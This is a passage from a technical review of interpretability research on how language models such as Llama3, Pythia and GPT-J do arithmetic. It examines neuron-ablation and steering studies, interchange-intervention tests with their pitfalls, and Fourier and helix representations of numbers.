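The difference between the two sets of prompts is weaker evidence, because it partly follows from how the neurons were labelled. A neuron is labelled "150 to 180" because it is more active on those results than on most others. Setting it to zero has little effect on prompts where its activation was already near zero. Removing almost any important neuron would therefore do more damage on the prompts that activate it most, whatever its role in the calculation.

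The wrong answers would be more informative than accuracy alone, which cannot distinguish systematic errors from random ones. The correct answer to 226 − 68 is 158. If the model loses the neurons for results ending in 8 but keeps those for the result's range, its errors should be numbers such as 157 or 159. If it loses the range neurons instead, its errors should be numbers such as 148 or 168.

### Removing the neurons that match one prompt

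In their second test, Nikankin and colleagues listed all the heuristics that the operands and result of each correctly solved problem satisfy. They then zeroed the neurons that had scored highest on those heuristics, up to a fixed number. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that the problem did not satisfy.

In all four models, removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. So a researcher can tell from a prompt's numbers alone which neurons the model needs to solve it. Memorised answers would not obviously lead to this result, because there is no reason why "226 - 68 = 158" should be stored in the same neurons as other subtractions with results near 160.

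However, the comparison is an uneven test of the labels. The researchers removed the matching neurons with the highest classification scores but chose the unmatched ones at random, so the two groups also differ in how strongly they fit their labels. For direct heuristics, the score in step 6 is based on how much a neuron contributes to the correct answer. High-scoring neurons for the rules that 226 − 68 satisfies will therefore mostly be ones that make the answer 158 more likely, and removing them is bound to reduce accuracy.

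For each prompt, a fairer comparison would separately remove two groups of neurons that contribute equally to the logit of the correct answer, one with labels that match the prompt and one without. If both removals did the same damage, the labels would add no information beyond the contributions.

### Why the model gets some prompts wrong

If the model answers by summing heuristics, it could fail because too few of them apply to a prompt, or because those that apply support the correct answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly higher for the correctly answered prompts, which fits the second.

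With 50 prompts in each group, a slight difference is weak evidence. The measure also ignores how strongly the heuristics support the wrong answer. A prompt can fail because they support 158 too little or because they support 168 too much, and either would eliminate the single-point lead in the earlier example. A better measure would be the neurons' contribution to the correct answer minus their contribution to the wrong answer that the model gave.

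The mix of operators could distort both comparisons. Llama3-8B gets 16 per cent of multiplications wrong but 3 per cent of additions, and broad rules such as "the result is even" fit more prompts in multiplication. If one operator made up a larger share of the failures than of the successes, that alone would make the number of matching neurons differ between the two groups. Comparing successes and failures within each operator would remove the problem.

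### The same neurons during training

A language model might use another method before it settles on heuristics, just as the small networks studied by Nanda and colleagues memorised before they generalised. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from many points in training. They examined copies from every 10,000 steps, starting at step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, and ending with the last at step 143,000.

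They first checked when the final model's heuristic neurons had acquired their labels. Some already had them at step 23,000, and the share grew gradually after that. They then ran each earlier copy with only the heuristic neurons it shared with the final model, and compared its faithfulness score with the score it reached with all its heuristic neurons. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79 per cent of the effect.

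Finally, they repeated the removal test on each copy, with 50 correctly solved prompts per operator. At every stage, removing the neurons that matched a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing random heuristic neurons. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer, or several hundred in all, brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues write on their project page that these results make an algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". For Pythia-6.9B that seems right, but mainly because the model is bad at arithmetic. It fails on 70 per cent of sums with operands up to 300, which a model with a working general method for addition should not do. It gets 75 per cent of the divisions right, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0.

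The result is much less informative about Llama3-8B, which gets nearly all such additions right and whose training history the study doesn't cover. The study also starts measuring Pythia at step 23,000, a sixth of the way through training, so an early phase of memorisation could have ended before the first measurement.

### Steering the model to a chosen wrong answer

Removing neurons can only make a model fail. If the neurons represent properties of the result, a researcher should also be able to use them to produce a particular wrong answer. Du and colleagues tried this with addition in Llama3-8B, aiming, for example, to make the model answer "120 + 16 =" with 137 instead of 136.

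They considered only rules about single digits of the result, such as "ends in 7" or "has 3 as its tens digit". At first they used Nikankin and colleagues' method to find the neurons for each digit, but with a threshold of 0.6 it labelled only 66 of their 320 neurons. This does not contradict the figure of 91 per cent, because their list left out ranges, operands and all remainders other than the last digit. The share of labelled neurons therefore depends heavily on which rules the researcher includes.

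They then trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, and its weights showed which neurons it relied on most for each digit. To turn a 6 into a 7, they set the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and the 50 most important neurons for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

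| Model and operation | Digit changed | Neurons used per digit value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, addition | Units | 50 | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B, addition | Tens | 50 | 68.1% |
| Llama3-8B, addition | Hundreds | 100 | 39.0% |
| Llama3-8B, subtraction | Units | 150 | 61.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B, addition | Units | 50 | 49.4% |

In Llama3-70B, the rate for the units digit in addition was 42.3 per cent. These rates are averages, and success varied widely between digits. Changing a final 8 into a 7 worked 99.9 per cent of the time, but changing a final 9 into a 4 only 21.9 per cent. Most of the difficult changes were between digits four or five apart. In the hundreds place, the method almost always failed when the original digit was 0 or 1.

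This pattern suggests that the neurons represent neighbouring digits in similar ways. If each digit had its own independent rule, such as "ends in 4" or "ends in 7", we would instead expect turning a 9 into a 4 to be about as easy as turning an 8 into a 7. Du and colleagues suspect a connection with evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix.

The neurons that work best for steering are those whose activations clearly separate one digit from the others. Du and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is the neuron's activation on sums with the chosen digit and the noise its activation on all other sums:

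$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma^2$ its variance. Neurons that the classifier ranked highly tended to have larger ratios. Steering with neurons chosen by this ratio alone worked much better than steering with random neurons, but clearly worse than steering with the classifier's choice. The classifier uses all 320 neurons at once, so it can use neurons that are informative only in combination.

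These are better tests than removal because the researchers specified the outcome in advance. However, Du and colleagues appear to count any answer that fits the new pattern as a success, so 147 might count as well as 137 in the example. The method is also a heavy intervention, overwriting up to 100 of the 320 most important neurons. They used the same technique to correct 213 of the model's 388 errors in the units digit, but they had to know the target digit beforehand.

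### Could the same neurons belong to an algorithm?

The removal and steering experiments are strong evidence that Llama3-8B uses neurons that respond to ranges, remainders and digits. Nikankin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model has no algorithm, but this doesn't follow. An algorithm inside the network would also have to write its answer to the output, and it could use the same neurons.

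Suppose a model subtracts 68 from 226 in two parallel steps. One estimates the result as about 160, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 8, to determine that the result ends in 8. The model then picks the number ending in 8 that is nearest to 160, which is 158. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, this procedure gives the right answer for every input, so it is an algorithm in the sense used here. The procedure resembles the two paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

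A researcher who examined this model would find neurons for ranges of results and neurons for final digits. Removing either kind would lower accuracy on the prompts that fit their labels, and removing both would bring accuracy close to zero. Changing the final-digit neurons from 8 to 7 would also steer the answer to 157. The main findings of the removal tests would all look the same as for a bag of heuristics.

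The labels leave the most important part of the calculation unexplained. A neuron that responds when a result lies between 150 and 180 must get information about that result from somewhere. Among the labels for Naganna and colleagues' addition neurons, 79 per cent concern the result rather than the operands. Saying that such a neuron "implements a result-range heuristic" describes its output, but not how the model worked out that 226 − 68 lies in that range. The model could have used rough rules about the operands or a precise intermediate value.

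The evidence that the heuristics act independently and in no order is also thin. Nikankin and colleagues themselves report that indirect heuristics supply information to later neurons, which already implies at least two stages in sequence. Similarly, when Du and colleagues adjusted neurons for the final digits of the operands as well as of the result, their success rate rose by 2 to 13 points on five difficult changes of digit.

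Researchers could test independence directly by measuring how far removing one type of neuron reduces the logit lead of 158 over a fixed wrong answer such as 168. Let $d_R$ be the reduction after removing the range neurons, $d_U$ the reduction after removing the final-digit neurons, and $d_{RU}$ the reduction after removing both. If the two types simply add their votes, then

$$d_{RU} \approx d_R + d_U$$

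A clear departure from this sum would show that one type influences the other, or that other components compensate for the loss. The test has to use logits because accuracy can stay at 100 per cent while the correct answer's logit lead shrinks, then collapse when that lead reaches zero. Agreement with the sum would support the view that the types act independently in the last stage of the calculation, but it would not show how information reached the neurons in that stage.

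Two later studies interpret the same kinds of neurons as parts of a more organised mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* examined the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit position in layers 15 to 24 of Llama3-8B. Many followed the familiar heuristics, but the type of heuristic usually matched the digit position. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. On this reading, a range heuristic may be part of a mechanism for one digit. The paper describes this analysis as small and exploratory, and choosing neurons for their sensitivity to single digits makes such a match more likely.

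*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) goes further and argues that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10. It identifies 28 addition neurons in layer 18, in groups that respond with different periods. Accuracy remained high when the researchers set all the other neurons in that layer to zero. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), the researchers found these neurons by starting from the calculation rather than from a list of rules. They first looked for directions in the activations that carried the values needed for addition, then selected the neurons whose output vectors pointed along those directions. The ablation left all other layers intact, so it does not show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. But the result makes it harder to treat periodic neurons as evidence that there is no algorithm.

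The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which neurons a researcher will find. Llama3-8B has to produce 158 as one token, so its late layers need the size and the final digit of the result at the same time. A model with single-digit tokens only has to produce the 1 first. In Gemma 2 9B, which works this way, *Modular Arithmetic* found no neurons sensitive to the units digits when the model was about to write the hundreds digit. The hundreds group took up 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each of the late layers. A model may therefore use a bag of rules for whole numbers partly because it has to write a whole number at once.

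## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping its intermediate values

The neurons for ranges and digits in Llama3-8B would look much the same in a bag of heuristics and in an algorithm. A more direct test starts from one particular algorithm and checks whether the network contains its intermediate values and uses them as the algorithm would. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe the test in three steps:

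1. Write the algorithm as a causal model, a diagram of named values in which arrows show which earlier values determine each one.
2. Propose a place in the network for each intermediate value. Researchers call this pairing an alignment.
3. Run the network on a base prompt, but replace the activations at one of these places with those from a source prompt. Make the same replacement in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

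The third step is an interchange intervention.

In Geiger and colleagues' example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ and then adds $z$. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base input's first sum, 3, with the source input's first sum, 9, should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network's output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, the chosen place in the network has the same role as $x + y$.

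A single pair is weak evidence, though. A place that stored $y + z$ would also produce 12 here, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With 4, 5, 9 as the source, the two hypotheses would predict different outputs, 12 and 15.

### A worked case: the carry in 27 + 38

Column addition of 27 and 38 starts with 7 + 8 = 15, which gives 5 in the units place and a carry of 1. The tens are then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 65. In 21 + 34, the units add up to 5, so there is no carry. If a model uses column addition and a researcher replaces the carry in the first sum with the "no carry" from the second, the tens digit should become 2 + 3 = 5 and the answer should become 55.

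This pair has a flaw, however. The answer to 21 + 34 is also 55, so a swap that copied the whole answer from the source prompt would pass the test. Other sources avoid the problem:

| Source prompt | Its carry | Column addition predicts for 27 + 38 | Copying the source's answer gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 41 + 52 | 0 | 55 | 93 |
| 46 + 29 | 1 | 65 | 75 |

The last row matters as much as the others. Both prompts have a carry, so the swap should change nothing, even though the numbers differ.

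A bag of heuristics has no single carry to replace. It might have neurons for "both units digits are large", for results in the 60s and for results ending in 5. Replacing some of them with their values from 41 + 52 would reduce the support for 65 and increase it for other numbers, but the remaining neurons would still support 65. The answer might stay at 65, change to 55 or become another number, depending on the numbers in the source prompt. A bag of heuristics could therefore pass on some pairs, but would be unlikely to pass on nearly all of them.

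Researchers measure this with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the activations at $L$ are replaced with those from $s$, and $A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when the intermediate value $X$ is replaced with the one from $s$. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

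A low IIA is evidence only against the algorithm, location and type of encoding that the researcher tested. For example, a model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's exact final digit would fail the carry test, but it may still be running an algorithm.

### Modular addition in small networks

The clearest positive cases come from 2023 and from very small networks. Nanda and colleagues, whose networks first memorised modular addition and then generalised, worked out the general method in detail. Their main network was a transformer with one layer that added numbers modulo 113. It represents each number $a$ as an angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network does with the identities

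$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For every possible answer $c$, the network then computes a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 113. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at each frequency, so the right answer has a clearly higher total than any of them.

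Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the sines and cosines that the formula predicts, rather than swapping intermediate values between prompts. This generally did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions worse, but removing other frequencies did not. The network was small enough for them to read much of the method from its weights, so they did not have to train a search to find the intermediate values. This makes their conclusion less open to the objections that later studies raised about larger models.

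Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. In the other method, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

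On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock, which is also 9 + 5 modulo 12. But the midpoint between 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The Pizza method therefore gives weak scores when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, and the network has to rely on circles with other frequencies for those cases:

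$$\text{score of } c \;\propto\; \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Because of the first factor, the score of the right answer should vary with $a - b$ under the Pizza but not under the Clock. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle at a time in the number representations. The scores varied as the Pizza predicts in a network whose attention weights they had fixed, but not in a network with ordinary attention. Both networks place numbers on circles, so finding the circles would not have shown which algorithm each network used.

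### Alpaca and the price range

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the swapping test to a much larger model, Stanford's seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. Alpaca's task was to determine whether a price lay between a lower and an upper limit. They report that Alpaca does this using a causal model with two true-or-false variables, one for each limit.

Suppose the limits are 2.00 and 5.00 dollars and the price is 6.00. The price is above the lower limit but not below the upper one, so the answer is "no". If a researcher replaces the second variable with the value "true" from another prompt, the causal model predicts "yes".

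The result showed that researchers could run such a test on a general-purpose language model, but the task is much easier than addition because it needs only two comparisons and no exact number. The output is also only "yes" or "no", so a swap that merely makes "yes" more likely will often match the prediction, whereas one that merely makes smaller numbers more likely would rarely turn 65 into exactly 55. All three studies are now dated, and none shows how current models add.

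### Searching for a direction

In a large model, an intermediate value such as a carry need not have a neuron of its own. It may lie along a direction in the residual stream, spread over thousands of numbers. The standard tool for finding it is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Wu and colleagues adapted for Alpaca. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, DAS rotates the activations of both prompts, swaps part of the rotated vector and rotates the result back. With a single direction $u$ of length 1, this amounts to

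$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source prompts. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. Only $u$ changes during training, until the outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, tests whether they can find the carry in two-digit addition. One of its examples replaces the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, so the answer should change from 42 to 32. With DAS, the IIA at the best layer was 65 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 35 per cent in Gemma 2. On multiple-choice questions, DAS found a variable for the position of the right answer with an IIA of over 90 per cent in both models.

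The carry scores look even weaker when compared with what trivial swaps would achieve. Half of the benchmark's pairs are random. The other half differ in the carry but keep other parts of the problem the same, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. A swap that did nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs, since both prompts often have the same carry, and wrong on all the non-random pairs, so it would score about 25 per cent overall. A swap that copied the source's answer would be right for 17 + 75, because the predicted answer and the answer to 11 + 71 are both 82. If all the pairs in that half work this way, copying would score about 50 per cent overall. Replacing the entire vector at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 45 per cent.

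The causal model also needs checking. In the benchmark's written description, the carry is 1 when the units add up to more than 10, which would miss the carry in 25 + 35. This may only be an error in the text, but researchers should run the causal model on every input without swaps before attributing a mismatch to the network.

*MIB* suggests that the scores may be low because the models have no carry variable, or because they encode it in a way that a method based on directions cannot find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that added a non-linear step to DAS. The entry improved the results on questions about cities, but its best layer for the carry again scored 65 per cent.

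### How a swap can create the effect it seems to find

A high score can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the predicted change in output by activating a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use for the task.

For example, suppose there are only two directions. The first is 1 on prompts with a carry and −1 on prompts without one, but no later layer uses it. The second can change the answer by 10, but it is 0 on all normal prompts. A base prompt with a carry is then at (1, 0), and a source prompt without one is at (−1, 0). Swapping along the first direction has no effect because no later layer uses it, and swapping along the second has no effect because both prompts have the value 0 there.

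Now suppose DAS picks the diagonal between them, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the prompts is (−2, 0), and its part along $u$ is (−1, −1), so the swap moves the base prompt from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The value along the second direction is now −1, which never occurs in normal use, and the answer falls by 10, so the test wrongly indicates that the model has a carry variable.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) was written by a group that includes several of the researchers behind the Alpaca study. According to the summary by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Parasite Features*, the reply argues that a variable the model really uses may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Finding that later layers ignore part of $u$ would then not prove that the variable is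 an illusion. This seems right, but researchers must still show that the model uses the variable. In the example, checking whether the swap produces activations outside their normal range would reveal the problem.

### When the mapping does the work

If a model encodes a carry along a curve, no single direction will capture it, so capturing it requires a more flexible mapping between activations and variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few conditions, an unrestricted mapping can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task.

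The two most important conditions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that every possible output has an activation that produces it. The first means that the activations still contain the whole problem, so the mapping can recover 27 + 38 from them. The second guarantees that some activation makes the network answer 55, and a flexible enough mapping can find it. In effect, the mapping carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

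The proof requires a network that solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found high scores in networks that could not solve it. They used the name-completing task familiar from GPT-2 small. A non-linear mapping reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained Pythia models with random weights. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear mappings followed the model's accuracy more closely.

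One of the test's main attractions was that it could distinguish networks that match a proposed algorithm from networks that don't. When Geiger and colleagues introduced it, they compared two networks on a difficult task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The network with 88 per cent accuracy partly matched their causal model, and the one with 46 per cent did not. A mapping that also fits untrained networks could not have made this distinction.

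The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that training will find it. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that compared pairs of vectors. For one of the three algorithms they tried, the non-linear mapping never got much above 50 per cent, and they suspect it was too small. The mapping for the name task also failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. A mapping is therefore much harder to fit by accident if it has to work on new values.

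### Even a nearly linear mapping can fail

Restricting the mapping to straight directions does not solve the problem, as the 2026 study by Sutter and colleagues shows. They returned to the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary DAS had done poorly, and used a slightly more flexible mapping that rotates the activations and may then stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. With this change, the carry test succeeded.

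The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the model. Its accuracy on two-digit additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. Nearly half of all such additions involve a carry, so accuracy should have dropped far more if the model had lost its only record of the carry and could no longer distinguish an answer of 65 from 55. The researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on the two dimensions the test had identified.

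They call such a finding a parasite feature. One direction separates prompts with a carry from prompts without one, and another changes the answer. The mapping connects these two directions even though the model does not. Both directions may be active in normal use, unlike in Makelov and colleagues' case. The researchers also built a feature in Pythia-1B that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman, a rule that no competent model of English would follow.

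The researchers could see the difference between a variable the model really uses and the supposed carry by moving prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the answers. When the model really uses a variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each prompt already lies in the region that produces its own output. For the supposed carry, all the prompts lay in a neutral region where the answer did not change. The researchers could raise or lower the answer by 10 only by moving the prompts out of that region, at right angles to the direction that separated the two groups.

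### Controls for a swapping test

These studies suggest several controls for anyone who wants to claim that a model runs an algorithm:

- **Test on new values.** Train the mapping on some operands and test it on others, because a mapping that has memorised its training pairs should then fail.
- **Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network.** If the score there is just as high, it says nothing about what the model has learned.
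- **Try to fit a false algorithm.** Sutter and colleagues used the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10. If a mapping can make a carry worth 7 as easily as 10, success with 10 is poor evidence for column addition.
- **Remove the variable.** Accuracy should fall on the problems that need it, and by much more than after removing the same number of random dimensions.

Choosing the type of mapping in advance also helps, but there is no agreed way to choose it. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues recommended linear mappings only where there is reason to believe the model encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to weigh the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and their paper offers no formal rule for doing so. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to show that a variable comes from the model and not from the mapping.

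The evidence so far weighs against Llama-3.1-8B using a carry, but it is incomplete. The strict mapping mostly failed, and the looser one succeeded by using dimensions that the model hardly depends on. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the model could still represent a carry in some non-linear form that neither mapping captured.

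## What has been found inside models that add numbers

The search for a carry in Llama-3.1-8B began with a known procedure, column addition. Other studies of addition instead recorded how activations vary with the numbers in a sum and inferred a method from the pattern. They all used models from 2024 or earlier, and they examined answers, or single digits of answers, that a model produces in one forward pass.

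### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The sums were phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model then solved 99.74 per cent of sums it had not seen in training.

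They used the logit lens to read off the model's preferred answer after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom right but often within 10 of the right one. They take this as evidence against memorisation, because a stored answer should appear all at once. But a bag of heuristics would also approach the answer gradually, so the result doesn't favour an algorithm over heuristics.

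They next looked at the score that each module adds to every candidate answer $c$. Fourier analysis rewrites such a list of scores as a sum of waves:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k c}{520} - \varphi_k\right)$$

Wave $k$ has size $A_k$, shift $\varphi_k$ and period $520/k$, which is the distance between its peaks. A wave with period 2 can favour all even numbers, and one with period 10 can favour all numbers ending in 8. A wave with period 520 has one broad peak, so it can only favour numbers near 108. A few waves stood out in GPT-2-XL, some with long periods and others with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2.5 repeats every 5 numbers, so it also depends on the remainder after division by 5. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest waves peaks at 108.

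To find out whether the model relies on these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the modules' outputs. They counted a wave as short if $k$ was at least 50, which means a period of 10.4 or less. Accuracy on the test sums was then:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs estimate the size of the answer and attention works out remainders. The errors the model made when parts of this process were removed fit that conclusion. Removing the MLPs' low-frequency components made its answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing attention's high-frequency components made them wrong by less than 6.

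The last column suggests a less clear division between attention and the MLPs. Removing short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by under 2 points when attention keeps its own, but by 51 points when attention has lost them too. The MLPs must therefore carry remainders as well, and can partly substitute for attention. The filter shows which modules write a remainder but not which calculate it, so attention may only pass on remainders that earlier MLPs computed.

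The short waves come from pre-training on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL trained on the same sums from random weights had none, and it reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, with frequent errors of 1. The much smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent from random weights. When the researchers gave it the pre-trained input vectors for its tokens and kept them fixed during training, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

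Nikankin and colleagues point out that ordinary models may not use these waves in the same way as fine-tuned ones. But Zhou and colleagues did find the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of cases, and Phi-2's in 73 per cent.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They propose that the residual stream at the token for a number $a$ has the form

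$$h_a \approx C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \ \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]^{\top}$$

The bracket holds nine values: the number itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four circles. The researchers used regression to fit the matrix $C$, which maps these values into the model's much larger vector space. They call the general shape a helix because, with a single circle, the numbers would wind upwards like a spiral staircase.

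The circles add precision that a line lacks. GPT-J's number vectors lie close to a straight line ($R^2$ = 0.997), but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding positions along that line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J.

They tested the formula by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum $a' + b$ with a different first operand, replaced the vector at $a'$ with the one the formula gives for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to $a + b$ rose.

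| What they patched in | Largest rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real vector for $a$ | 8.34 |
| Helix (nine values) | 7.21 |
| Nine main directions of variation in the data | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix preserves 86 per cent of the effect on the logit, which is a different measure from accuracy. The fit is more convincing because a helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked for the rest, while one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

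The helix fits small numbers in addition, but perhaps not numbers in general. For multiplication by 1.5, it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real vector and 6.65 for the nine main directions. GPT-J's number vectors also jump at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the last token.
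2. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a + b$.
3. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logits of matching answers.

They call this method the Clock, after the one that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. The main evidence is that a helix for $a + b$ fits the last token's vector very well. In some layers, the helix's nine values worked better in the patching test than 27 of the main directions of variation.

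The match is looser at the level of neurons. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the prompts when all the others were set to their averages. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with a formula made of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs, so the formula misses about a quarter of what these neurons do. Because the formula already includes $a + b$, it can show that a neuron responds to the sum but not how the network obtained it.

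That missing step is the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, but they could not isolate this calculation. It is premature to call the method the Clock, because the rival Pizza method also ends with circles for $a + b$. The helix for $a + b$ also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the three models that adds reliably. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the reason is its gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. This is a little odd, since the trigonometric identities require multiplication.

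### Why the errors are multiples of 10

The circles do offer a good explanation of the errors. Suppose a model scores each candidate answer $c$ by how well it matches the sum on all four circles, with equal weights:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(a+b-c)}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

For 36 + 59, the right answer 95 scores 4. The answer 96 scores only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they differ from 95 on the largest circle alone. A small disturbance is enough to produce an error of 10. (195 also scores 4, so the model needs the straight part of the helix to rule it out.)

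Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74 per cent were off by exactly 10. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too small, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether such errors were more common when the units digits added up to more than 10. They found no significant difference. A strong link would very likely have shown up in a sample of about a thousand wrong numbers, so a faulty reading of the helix is a more likely cause than a faulty carry.

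### Separate neurons for separate digits

*Modular Arithmetic* gives a different account of Llama3-8B, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. The researchers picked neurons whose activations best distinguish the digit pairs at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then swapped one group's activations between prompts. Since 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, putting the units group's activations from the second prompt into the first should give 573.

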